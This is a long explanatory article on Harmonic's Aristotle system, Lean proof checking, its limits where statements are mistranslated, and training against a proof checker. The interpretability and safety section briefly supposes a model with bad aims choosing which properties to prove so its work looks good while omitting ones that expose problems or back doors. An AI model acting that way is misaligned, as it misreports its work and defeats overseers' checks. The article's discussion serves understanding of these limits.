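# Tudor Achim's interviews on machine-verified AI reasoning

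## Tudor Achim, Harmonic and the record of interviews

Tudor Achim is co-founder and chief executive of Harmonic, a company in Palo Alto, California, that trains AI to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In podcasts, press interviews and talks since 2024, he has argued that such checking makes AI output trustworthy and provides a training signal with no upper limit, and that AI will settle the great open problems of mathematics. He holds a bachelor's degree in computer science from Carnegie Mellon and was a doctoral candidate at Stanford, according to *The future of formal mathematics is here* (2025), the notice for his lecture at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. According to an episode description on Audible, his background also includes competitive piano, computational biology and machine learning at Quora, and he left his doctorate early. He then co-founded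 Helm.ai, an autonomous driving company, and was its chief technology officer.

Achim founded Harmonic in 2023 with Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the trading company Robinhood. Tenev, who left a doctorate in mathematics after a year, is Harmonic's executive chairman. The company's product is Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. Harmonic raised $75 million in September 2024 in a round led by Sequoia Capital, $100 million in July 2025 in a round led by Kleiner Perkins, and $120 million in November 2025 in a round led by Ribbit Capital. Its valuation rose from $325 million to $1.45 billion in fourteen months. Nvidia joined the last round late, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026).

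The company calls its goal "mathematical superintelligence", and the meaning has shifted a little. When Harmonic announced the first of those rounds, it defined the term as AI that exceeds humans in mathematical ability. In February 2026, on the *Mathematical Superintelligence* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tenev said it really means formal verification combined with AI. The first definition sets a level of ability and the second names a method, so a system could meet either without the other.

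### "Mathematics is reasoning"

Many AI companies expected mathematical skill to emerge as they scaled up general models. Achim and Tenev chose to teach a model mathematics directly, on the premise that, in Achim's words, "mathematics is reasoning". By mathematics he means the process by which people break their understanding into small logical steps that others can verify for themselves, which includes solving a physics problem or doing one's taxes. He had put more weight on agreement in *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*, a 2024 episode of the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data. He described how two people discussing something rigorous write down the rules of what they are modelling, agree on them, and derive conclusions from them.

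Achim builds on this premise with what he calls a bet. He reasons that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, so a system that is very good at mathematics should also be very good at science and engineering.

Achim likes cases where mathematics found a use long after someone invented it, such as the nineteenth-century geometry that general relativity needed, or the number theory that now secures digital commerce. He also cites the physicist Eugene Wigner's essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics. These cases support the premise that theorems are useful, but they aren't evidence for the bet that a model that has learned to prove theorems becomes better at chemistry. By 2026, Achim was also giving a separate reason to invest, which holds even if the bet fails. He said the work would produce a great deal of new mathematics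 for people to apply later.

Achim has two kinds of evidence for the bet, people and code. The evidence from people on Training Data is mostly Tenev's own experience. He recalled studying little besides mathematics at university and finding programming and contracts easy afterwards, because their logic was simple next to abstract algebra. One founder's recollection can't show how much the training helped, since someone who can get through graduate analysis might well have picked up contracts quickly anyway. Achim's broader remark about mathematically strong people has the same weakness. The host, Pat Grady, didn't challenge it, and said it "stands to reason" the same would work in AI.

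The code evidence is better, because it concerns machines. Achim called it "an open secret in the industry" that training on a lot of code makes language models much better at reasoning benchmarks, and he expected large mathematical datasets to do more. Lean proofs are themselves code, so the analogy is close. But he offered no study and no figure, and reasoning benchmarks consist largely of mathematics, logic and programming puzzles. A gain there says something about neighbouring quantitative fields and very little about anything further off. (To be fair to Achim, the neighbouring fields are all he bets on.)

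A direct test would be to train one model further on formal proofs and compare its work on physics or engineering problems before and after. Achim reports no such comparison on either podcast. Aristotle would be hard to test this way because Harmonic sometimes starts from models already trained on general text, and that training may explain whatever Aristotle can do outside mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used models that reasoned in ordinary language and reached the same gold-medal level as Harmonic, so teaching formal mathematics directly was evidently not the only way to reach that level.

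The two founders disagree about how far machine-verified reasoning can extend beyond quantitative fields. In 2024 Achim said that a system good at mathematics "might not immediately write the world's best history essays". Tenev thought that it could write them in the long run, and credited his own good history essays to his mathematics. Achim replied, "We'll see." Their views had changed little by February 2026. Achim limited the approach to problems where people can agree on what a valid sequence of reasoning steps is, which for him means things "quantitative and logical in nature". Tenev answered that the first version of Aristotle, given the sentence "all is love", would have built a small theory around it and proved that it was probably true. He could imagine a later version that pulled news from the internet, wrote down axioms and checked facts against them.

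Tenev's example supports Achim's position more than his own. A proof that all is love would depend on how the system defined "all" and "love", and any reader who doubted the conclusion would dispute the definitions. In The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don't make stuff up?* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times interview with the founders, Meta research scientist Angela Fan made the general point that outside mathematics there is often no absolute right or wrong for an AI system to work towards. Still, Achim and Tenev are partly answering different questions. Achim's boundary concerns what a machine could check, while Tenev's story about his essays is about whether skill carries over from mathematics to other subjects. A model could write better history after learning mathematics even if no program could ever grade the result.

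### How Lean turns a proof into a program

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. The New York Times piece describes it as a language made specifically for proving mathematical statements. But Tenev says that de Moura, who is not a mathematician, wrote it to verify software, and that its popularity with mathematicians came as a surprise.

On Training Data, Achim used types to explain how a Lean function can prove a theorem. In most programming languages, a function declares the type of data it takes in and the type it returns, for example taking a whole number and returning a piece of text. Lean's types can also express mathematical statements, so a function's input types can be the assumptions of a theorem and its output type the conclusion. If a function with those types compiles, it is a proof that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

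The two-line theorem below is the chain of implications that Achim talked through on The Cognitive Revolution: if A is true, A implies B, and B implies C, then C is true.

```lean
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

The first line states the theorem, in which A, B and C are arbitrary propositions. The input `a` is a proof of A, `f` is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and `g` does the same from B to C. The C after the last colon is the output type, which is the proposition to prove. The second line proves it by applying `f` to `a` to get a proof of B, then applying `g` to that to get a proof of C. A gap in the argument shows up as a type error. For example, Lean would have rejected `f (g a)`, because `g` needs a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A.

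The kernel, a small core program inside Lean, makes the final check. Achim explains it through chess. A theorem is a claim that one position can lead to another, a proof is a list of moves, and the kernel checks that each move is in the rule book and that the last one reaches the target position. The short rule book consists of the basic logic of the language (the "calculus of constructions") and three axioms. Propositional extensionality treats two statements that imply each other as equal. Quotient soundness similarly equates objects that a mathematician has decided to count as the same. The third is the axiom of choice, which Achim describes as the uncontroversial idea that one can pick an element from a non-empty set.

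That description understates the axiom. Ordinary set theory needs no special axiom to pick an element from a single non-empty set. Mathematicians once disputed whether they could pick from infinitely many sets at once with no rule for doing so, and Lean's axiom allows that too. Nearly all working mathematicians accept it today, so the point matters little in practice. Achim's next remark, that physics, economics and biology also rest on these axioms, matters more. This is true of the mathematics inside an economic model, but it takes data to show whether the model fits an economy. Achim says much the same about physics later in the conversation, when he allows that only an experiment can settle some things about the universe.

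Lean's users usually build on mathlib, an open-source library of mathematics that thousands of mathematicians and students have written and proved in the language, rather than starting from axioms. Using one of its theorems is like calling a function from any software library. When Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it pointed him to a mathlib theorem of that name. Achim expects the library to end up like "every math textbook in the world merged into one". In 2024 Tenev called it incomplete and said it had very little geometry.

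A proof in Lean that the kernel accepts is a formal proof. Mathematicians have always written informal proofs, which use ordinary language, leave out routine steps, and count as correct once enough qualified readers agree that they are. Tenev's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which counted as proved when a group of experts had read the argument and agreed that it was complete. Language models can do some of that reading, but according to a feature in Nature they still miss many errors and report others that are not there. Achim considers formal reasoning to be informal reasoning in enough detail for a computer to check, so he sees no deep divide between the two kinds of proof.

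He and Tenev settled on the formal kind after a thought experiment in 2023. Suppose that in ten years someone asks a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it returns 100,000 pages. Achim thought one might as well throw them away, since they would probably contain a mistake and no person could take the argument in. That page count turned out to be too low. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, made with the company's model Claude. Alpöge put the written versions at more than 250,000 pages and published about 17 million lines of Lean instead. The Lean and mathlib communities certified the code within a day, which answered Achim's worry about mistakes, but understanding the argument will take longer.

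### Why 2023

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, is decades old. Sequoia's Sonya Huang asked the founders why anyone should start a company like Harmonic now. Achim first answered that he had talked with a friend around 2015 and 2016 about applying reinforcement learning to theorem proving, but no good AI system could then choose from an unlimited set of actions. A Go player has a few hundred points on which to place a stone, while a mathematician can write anything as the next step. Language models, which generate text piece by piece, gave researchers a way to propose such steps.

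The second answer was that Lean had become good. Twenty years earlier, Achim said, formal methods were hardly used outside formal logic and parts of graph theory, where the four-colour theorem was the big success. Mathlib changed that by giving people, and then machines, a body of results to build on. He dated the official release of Lean 4, the current version, to September 2023. Tenev put more emphasis on luck when he told the story in 2026. He said Lean 3 had been "essentially beta software", and that both Lean 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived at about the time the company started.

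This is a good explanation of why the field took off when it did. It explains less well why Harmonic in particular should win, because everyone else had the same language models and free library. Tenev said that he and Achim "were just the first to see that", but Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also worked with formal proofs, reached silver-medal level at the IMO in 2024, a year before Aristotle's gold.

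### The interviews

Achim gave most of his long interviews alongside Tenev, and their statements are easy to confuse. On *Training Data*, for instance, Tenev made nearly all the predictions with dates; asked when Harmonic would win the IMO, Achim said only "soon". Metacast's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…* (2024) dates the *Training Data* episode to 24 September 2024, the month in which Sequoia led Harmonic's first large round, so the founders were talking to their own investors. Labenz pushed harder, asking why the certainty of mathematics should extend to fields that have nothing like it.

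TechCrunch published Achim's guarantee of "no hallucinations" in quantitative domains, which The Decoder and TechBriefly's *This startup claims it has solved AI hallucination problem* (2025) quoted. The 2026 record also includes a second joint podcast, Summation with Auren Hoffman's *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence* (2026), and a TED talk that Achim gave alone, summarised in Recall's *The Path to Mathematical Superintelligence* (2026).

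| Date | Appearance | Speakers | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 | Training Data (Sequoia Capital) | Achim and Tenev | Lean as types, the transfer bet, "why now", early forecasts |
| September 2024 | The New York Times (reprint in The Star) | Achim and Tenev | An early demonstration of Aristotle, with outside researchers on its limits |
| July 2025 | TechCrunch (quoted in The Decoder) | Achim | The "no hallucinations" guarantee and the domains it covers |
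| 3 December 2025 | Lecture at SLMath | Achim | Aristotle's components, presented to mathematicians |
| 18 February 2026 | The Cognitive Revolution | Achim and Tenev | The kernel and axioms, the limits of the method, the outlook for 2030 |
| 24 March 2026 | Summation with Auren Hoffman | Achim and Tenev | Mathematics compared with code, and software without bugs |
| By 12 August 2026 | TED talk (summary by Recall) | Achim | The case for a general audience, starting from Babylonian mathematics |

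Harmonic achieved its gold-medal result in 2025, although some podcast listings date it to July 2024. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* gives the result as five of the six problems from the 2025 contest, and in September 2024 Sequoia's hosts were still asking when the company would win.

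## What a machine-checked proof guarantees in mathematics and software

Achim's promise of reliable answers grew bolder between 2024 and 2025. "If the system can output an answer," he told The New York Times, "it is basically guaranteed to be correct" (Metz, 2024, *A bot called Aristotle*). In July 2025, as Harmonic was launching a phone app, he dropped the "basically" and told TechCrunch that in quantitative reasoning "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations" (*Harmonic, the Robinhood CEO’s AI math startup, launches an AI chatbot app*). Then in February 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution, he called hallucinations "a key part of a reasoning system" and said that pursuing language models without them "doesn't really make much sense".

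The statements are consistent because they describe different stages of the work. During its search, Aristotle proposes steps and intermediate results, and many of them are false. Achim said the part that reasons in ordinary language makes "enormous quantities of mistakes". Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and Harmonic releases only a proof that has passed the whole check. A bad guess therefore wastes some computing time, and an odd one occasionally turns out to be an idea nobody had written down. The AI Report summarised his view in an interview, saying that the problem is unverifiable hallucination and that AI shouldn't grade its own homework.

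The "if" in the 2024 version limits Achim's guarantee to the answers that Aristotle gives. He promises nothing about how many questions it can answer, and it failed on the sixth problem of the 2025 IMO. A system that sometimes returns no answer is still useful. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who champions Lean, complained that language models don't indicate when they can't answer a question and that a single hallucination is enough to break a proof. He wrote this on the blog that also published Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems*, an early user's account of working with Aristotle.

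### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Achim showed The New York Times a puzzle about whether the highest row minimum in a 10-by-10 table of numbers can ever exceed the lowest column maximum. Aristotle answered "No" and wrote a Lean proof. Metz pointed out that ChatGPT might also get this right, but without the proof.

The argument is short. Any row and any column cross at one entry, and that entry is at least the row's minimum and at most the column's maximum:

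row minimum ≤ shared entry ≤ column maximum

This holds for every row and every column, including the row with the largest minimum and the column with the smallest maximum.

The first line below states the fact correctly in Lean, where `a i k` is the entry in row i and column k, `⨅ k` takes the smallest value as k varies, and `⨆ k` takes the largest. The second line is a mistranslation with two letters swapped, so it compares row minima with row maxima.

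```lean
∀ i j, (⨅ k, a i k) ≤ ⨆ k, a k j   -- row minima, column maxima
∀ i j, (⨅ k, a i k) ≤ ⨆ k, a j k   -- row minima, row maxima
```

The second statement is false. In a table with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), the row minima are 0 and 1, and so are the row maxima, so the largest minimum, 1, is greater than the smallest maximum, 0. A 10-by-10 table with one row of zeros and nine rows of ones is also a counterexample. A system working from the second statement could prove that such a table exists and answer "Yes" to a question whose answer is "No". Lean would accept the proof because every step is valid.

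A machine-checked proof guarantees the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the question. On The Cognitive Revolution, Tenev said that a proof that passes needs no human verification, provided that the kernel has no bug and the user has set up the statement properly. Moments later, Achim omitted these conditions when he said, "if Lean accepts it, then it's right."

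A wrong formal statement is a much larger risk than a bug in Lean's kernel, though Tenev mentioned the two together. Everyone who uses Lean relies on the same small kernel, many people have vetted it, and if one of them finds a bug, it can be fixed for everyone. The statement is new each time, and perhaps only one person will ever read it. The danger is greatest when a user types a question in ordinary language and leaves the translation, or autoformalization, to Aristotle. Tenev said he knew of no competitor as good at this, which may be true but isn't something Lean can verify.

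A machine-checked proof leaves the user much less to read. Buzzard said that after Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check that the statement was translated correctly, a step he called "an important part of the process". To do this, they read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

### Erdős problem 124

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which fellow mathematician Thomas Bloom now collects on a website. On a Friday in late November 2025, Boris Alexeev picked several open ones by hand and ran Aristotle on them overnight. He woke to an email reporting that Aristotle had solved problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections in 1997.

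The problem starts with a set of bases, which are whole numbers of 3 or more. In each base d, the allowed numbers are the sums of distinct powers of d, which are the numbers whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of one allowed number from each base, provided that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

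Everything turns on whether 1, which is d to the power 0, counts as a power. In the 1997 version it does, and then a few lines settle the matter:

1. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and pick any one of them, x.
2. In each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Across all the bases they therefore add up to at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1.
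4. So if the smaller powers can make every number up to their own total, adding x extends that range without leaving a gap. Starting from 1, this reaches every whole number.

Erdős had posed a different version in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li. That version excludes the smallest powers, including 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The total in step 3 can then fall a few units short, which can leave gaps, so the argument fails.

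Within days, mathematicians discussed the result in Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum. Buzzard replied first that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the Lean statement was correct before everyone got excited. Bloom then called it a correct proof of a question that Erdős had asked in at least one source. He added that this was the easier of two versions, at about the level of a competition problem, and that the proof did not appear to address the harder one. He speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997. Alexeev also thinks that Erdős probably intended a different formulation. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a public library of conjectures written in Lean, now states the two versions separately and credits Aristotle only with the easier one.

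The reports that Aristotle proved an easier version of the problem were therefore right, though we can only guess what Erdős intended. This case is also subtler than the table with the swapped letters. Aristotle proved what Erdős wrote, and the mistake was probably in how Erdős worded his idea. Even a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved that mistake.

Alexeev also found cruder errors. The Lean version of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this error. Problem 56 omitted a hypothesis that readers had assumed. Two mathematicians had refuted the intended version in 1994 with a parameter equal to 212, while Aristotle refuted the version as written with small values such as 2. Alexeev concluded that such errors were "more frequent than I had expected".

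Aristotle exposed these errors itself, which supports Achim's case, but it did so because the faulty statements were suspiciously easy to settle. An error that leaves a statement hard and plausible would not be exposed this way. Alexeev wrote the final Lean statement for part of problem 367 by hand as a safeguard, according to *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, a summary by dwohnitmok. Problem 728, which AI also solved, had to be repaired too, because Terence Tao noted that its original wording allowed unwanted trivial solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that Bloom has had to judge which version of a problem is sensible where Erdős was ambiguous.

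### Software needs a specification

In 2024, on Sequoia Capital's podcast, Achim imagined a future in which engineers prove safety-critical software correct, and then software in general. Tenev expected most new software to be provably correct within five to ten years. He also expected engineers to collaborate more on specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, than on code. Proofs are attractive because they cover every possible input, not just the few chosen for a test.

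In February 2026, Achim said that some of Aristotle's users were checking whether two inputs to a piece of cryptographic code could ever give the same output. Others, he said, might be asking whether any sequence of inputs could send an autopilot controller into "an unstable dead zone". The first example shows why it matters which property is proved. If two messages encrypted to the same text under one key, the recipient couldn't tell them apart, so a proof that this never happens is useful. But a hash function maps inputs of any length to outputs of a fixed size, so some inputs must share an output. A useful proof would instead show that nobody can find two such inputs in a reasonable time, which is much harder to state, let alone prove.

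Achim also said that Aristotle had "topped out" VERINA, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta (spelled "Varina" in the podcast's transcript). *Verina* (2025) consists of 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a description, code, a specification, a proof and tests. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Aristotle proved that 160 of the programs met their specifications and that 23 did not, which settles 96.8% of them. Vikram Shanker of Harmonic wrote in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (2025) that this was the verification part of the benchmark, so Aristotle started from finished programs and specifications.

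The 23 failures are the most interesting part. About one entry in eight, in a benchmark that its makers call high-quality, paired a program with a specification it didn't meet. One of these programs returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, and the specification demanded that tied numbers come in order of first appearance, a rule that the program broke. Harmonic lists this as a proof that the algorithm "has a bug", and further down blames the specification. The proof is compatible with either verdict, because it establishes only that the two disagree. (It also ends with `native_decide`, a command that makes Lean compile and run a calculation, so it trusts Lean's much larger compiler as well as the kernel. Luckily anyone can check this example by hand.)

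Software outside such collections seems to be harder for Aristotle. On VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 real-world verification tasks, Aristotle scored 69% and Aleph Prover scored 94%, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*. Logical Intelligence makes Aleph, so it has an interest in the comparison.

Harmonic released a version of Aristotle for working engineers on 27 October 2026. It handles C, the language of much low-level software, and Verilog, which engineers use to describe chip circuits. The product page, Harmonic's *Aristotle*, describes the procedure. A conventional compiler, with no AI in it, translates the code into Lean. Engineers write the properties they want as assertions in the code, or describe them in English and let Aristotle write the theorem. Aristotle then searches for a proof, and the kernel checks each step. Aristotle reports each property as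 proved, refuted or unresolved. It lists the assumptions behind each proof and gives a counterexample that the engineer can run for each refuted property.

This is a more careful promise than "no hallucinations", and the list of assumptions is a real improvement. But the page's claim that "a result never rests on the AI being right" is true of the proof and not of a theorem that Aristotle has translated from an English sentence, because the kernel can't check that translation against what the engineer meant.

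A specification can also be accurate but incomplete. Harmonic's example is Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of web servers by asking for a longer reply than they were due. The property to prove is "The response is never longer than the request." This would have stopped the attack, but a reply of the right length that contained someone else's password would also satisfy it. Aristotle can now analyse code and suggest properties to prove, which should help with omissions. But if the code contains a mistake, the suggested properties may reflect that mistake instead of what the programmer intended.

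The release came with a trial at DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) describes two exercises reported in a workshop abstract by authors affiliated with General Atomics. In the first, Aristotle examined Verilog already in use in a diagnostic system and found multiple rare errors that could have taken people days to find. In the second, which took four hours, it started from a research paper and a 254-word prompt, recreated a calculation in C, generated a Verilog version to run on faster hardware, and proved the two versions equivalent bit for bit.

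The first exercise is the better evidence for Achim, since the errors were in hardware designs that people were relying on. In the second, the proof of equivalence shows that the Verilog does what the C does. If Aristotle had misread the paper, both versions would have contained the same mistake and the proof would still have succeeded. The facility could check for this by comparing the result with the version of the algorithm already in its plasma control system.

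The model behind a proof can also fail to match the physical machine. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Junior, 2026) examines programs for cheap industrial controllers, which existing tools verify as if whole numbers had no upper limit. On a 16-bit board the largest ordinary integer is 32,767, and anything above it wraps round to a negative number. If a sensor reading of 1,023 is multiplied by 40, the result should be 40,920, but the board stores −24,616, and an alarm set to go off above 30,000 stays silent. A safety proof that assumes unlimited integers therefore doesn't apply to the board. Conversely, when Junior modelled the 16-bit limit but allowed sensor values that the hardware can't produce, the check raised false alarms in 54 of 123 real programs and found no genuine defects.

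Verification has gone furthest with properties that require little knowledge of what a program is for. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers used the company's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a scale that supports what Achim hoped for in 2024. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library with these guarantees can still return wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in those areas, but the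 23 failures on VERINA also support their argument.

### Interpretability and safety

Labenz asked Achim on The Cognitive Revolution whether Harmonic had done any work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Achim replied that people often want interpretability as "a proxy for trustworthiness", to ensure that a system does the right thing and follows the user's intent. He said Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront" by making its model produce formal proofs, which a reader can follow from one definition to the next. He was curious about how the model does mathematics, but would rather learn from its solutions to hard problems than examine its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

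Machine checking gives strong grounds for trusting a system that only proves theorems people have stated. A mathematician who has checked the statement can accept the proof without knowing anything about the model that produced it, which is true of very little other AI output. Even a model that was trying to deceive couldn't get a false theorem accepted unless it found a bug in the checker.

A machine-checked proof gives less assurance about the user's intent, which it reflects only through the statement being proved. If Aristotle writes the theorem or suggests which properties to prove, a model with bad aims could choose properties that make the work look good and omit one that would expose a problem, and every proof would still check. C code with no memory errors can still contain a back door unless someone specifies that it must not. There is no sign that Aristotle does anything like this.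 But a model's aims matter most in situations that nobody has specified, where a proof checker has nothing to check. Tenev said he hoped Aristotle would one day power a spacecraft, like a benevolent HAL 9000, and Achim agreed that a safe one "sounds great". The original HAL killed its crew because of its goals, so better logic would not have prevented the deaths.

Correct results can also do harm. When Aristotle refutes a property, it supplies an input that triggers the fault, which can help the code's owner fix it or an intruder begin an attack. Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and offers formal verification as a defence. Aristotle works from source code, which gives owners an advantage, but much C code is public.

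Labenz asked both founders whether they worried about safety, and only Tenev answered. He said they were "not so worried" for now, because the system's output was limited to Lean files and it couldn't send requests to anyone's email account. He thought the first dangers from AI would look like cybersecurity incidents, caused by models that run on their own and interact with other systems. He said Harmonic would have to take safety "much more seriously" once it connected its model to the outside world, and that it could learn from others' mistakes because it probably wasn't "at the danger frontier".

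Tenev's reason has little to do with proof, since a model that wrote unchecked essays and had no internet connection would be constrained in the same way. The constraint is also loosening. Eight months after that conversation, Harmonic was advertising checks on every change that a customer's coding agents make, and Aristotle's outputs were no longer only Lean files, since it had written C and Verilog in the trial at DIII-D. People still decide whether to run what Aristotle writes, so it is some way from acting by itself.

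## Training a model against a proof checker

Harmonic also uses Lean to train its models. On Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2024, Achim described a collection of agents that try to solve problems. Lean accepts or rejects each attempt, and Harmonic uses the results as training signals. He said the agents start with "really simple things" rather than the Riemann hypothesis, then move on to harder problems as they improve, in a process that amplifies itself.

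The proofs this loop produces are synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by AI systems. Achim called them "the fuel for the model" because there was little other data to train on. Mathlib's contributors write general, compact proofs of advanced theorems, which he thought were a poor fit for problem solving.

Asked what sets the pace of improvement, Achim answered "energy". More energy allows more attempts in parallel, which produce data faster. He began to say that nothing else limited the rate, then said there were "a bunch of rate-limiting steps" but no fundamental constraint. Tenev named two of those steps: the gaps in mathlib, and the need for models to create new theories and formalise things no human had formalised.

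### No upper bound

Achim was most excited that the training loop never has to stop. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, but Go has an optimal strategy because it has two opposed players and no hidden information. A program that found that strategy could not improve further. Mathematics has "no upper bound", he said, so Harmonic can "keep putting compute in and it's going to keep getting better". He expected AI to eventually solve problems that are much harder than the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has yet been able to write down.

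Achim is right that the theorems won't run out, but the same logic implies that proving them can take an enormous amount of computation. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. If there were a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof for a provable statement of a given length, a program could decide by trying every possible proof up to that limit. No such limit exists, so a one-line statement may need a proof too long for any computer to find. Go's ceiling is also mostly theoretical, since no program is known to play the full game perfectly, so the practical limit in both cases is the available computation.

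An unlimited supply of problems therefore doesn't imply a steady rate of progress. The model learns most from problems it solves some of the time, because it has little to learn from those it always solves, and those it never solves add no accepted proofs to the data. As an illustration, suppose each new level of difficulty made success ten times rarer. On a fixed budget, collecting the same number of accepted proofs would take ten times as long at each level as at the one before. Training counteracts this by making success more common, and only experiment can show which effect is stronger. In 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution, both founders described progress so far as a "smooth exponential", but the language models and the computing power available to them had been growing too.

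### Correct or incorrect

The main difficulty, which Achim raised, is that Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. It "doesn't itself tell you whether you're getting closer to the answer", he said, which left "a lot of open scientific challenges". He was replying to Pat Grady, one of Sequoia's hosts, who had suggested that an objective reward and no humans in the loop should make progress extremely fast.

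Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a proof needs four lemmas, or intermediate results, and that a model finds each one in one attempt out of ten. If Lean judges only the whole proof, all four must come right together:

chance of success = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Suppose a proof needs four lemmas, and each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting each lemma right. If the checker only accepts or rejects whole proofs, the model needs about 10,000 attempts on average, and a proof with three correct lemmas is rejected just like one with none. If the model can submit each lemma separately and keep the ones that pass, it needs about ten attempts per lemma, or 40 in all. With eight lemmas, it needs about 100 million attempts if it submits whole proofs and 80 if it submits lemmas separately.

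The smaller totals apply only if somebody already knows which lemmas to prove. Choosing them is much of the work, but a model can often choose badly and still succeed. If only one plan in 20 were any good, and each bad plan wasted 100 attempts, the four-lemma proof would still take only about 2,000 attempts.

Tenev proposed measuring difficulty by the number of lines of Lean a solution takes, so that a model could practise on small chunks before large ones. This works for problems that already have a proof, but nobody knows how many lines an open problem would take, and a short proof can still be hard to find.

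### The value of future proofs

In the 2026 interview, Achim said that Harmonic optimises for the "net present value of future proofs", which he then rephrased as the computation those proofs will require. Net present value is an investor's term for what future income is worth today. In training, this means a proof is worth rewarding if learning from it will reduce the computation needed to find later, harder proofs.

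Harmonic discourages brute force. A model can prove that something holds for every number below 1,000 by checking them all, and this often succeeds on easy problems early in training. But it doesn't work for claims about all whole numbers, so a model that has learned nothing else will get stuck. If two proofs both avoid brute force, Harmonic prefers one that is much shorter and more efficient. These preferences can conflict, because brute force is sometimes the most efficient way to solve the current problem. Achim said his researchers balance them using their intuitions about what will help in the long run.

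Human judgement still plays a part, because Harmonic can't calculate the value of proofs that nobody has found yet, and the net present value is better understood as a guide for its researchers than as a formula. But no human grades the proofs. When Labenz asked whether a panel of mathematicians reviewed them for elegance, Achim said the company had done "essentially zero of that", and that he would feel sorry for anyone who had to compare AI proofs for a living. He wants to build in as few assumptions as possible and run reinforcement learning at scale. He cited Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

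A strict reading of that essay might suggest starting without human mathematics at all, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without human games. In 2024 Tenev called a move in AlphaZero's direction "inevitable". Achim was more pragmatic in 2026, calling pretrained language models "a great starting point" because they reduce the resources needed for future proofs, though he acknowledged they might bias a system towards human ways of doing mathematics. Harmonic is experimenting with adding systems that haven't learned from people, but he said the bias hadn't been the limiting factor so far.

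### How Aristotle worked in 2025

Harmonic's technical report of October 2025 describes the version of Aristotle that attempted that year's IMO problems. Its core was a search through possible Lean proofs. A language model proposed a fragment of Lean, Lean ran it and returned whatever remained to be proved, and the model proposed another. The same model also scored how promising each unfinished proof looked.

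When Aristotle's search had several possible next steps, only one had to work, so it tried the most promising. When a step split the proof into cases, every case had to be proved, so it began with the hardest to avoid wasting time on the easy ones if that one failed. It could also try to disprove any goal, and abandon the goal if it succeeded.

The scores address Achim's caveat about Lean. Harmonic trained the scoring on goals that the search had proved and on nearby goals that it had disproved or failed to prove after significant effort, so a score estimates progress. Harmonic also turned the proofs of intermediate goals into proofs of standalone theorems, so one hard problem could supply many smaller training examples.

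The problems were less synthetic than the proofs. Harmonic took statements from open-source collections and in-house data and translated them into Lean automatically, because there were too many to translate by hand. A mistranslation is less harmful in training than in a user's question, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still an example of valid reasoning. Still, when a human proof was available, Harmonic used an AI judge to discard Lean proofs that didn't match it.

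For hard problems, Aristotle added a layer of informal reasoning:

1. It wrote a proof in ordinary language.
2. It broke the proof into lemmas with very short proofs.
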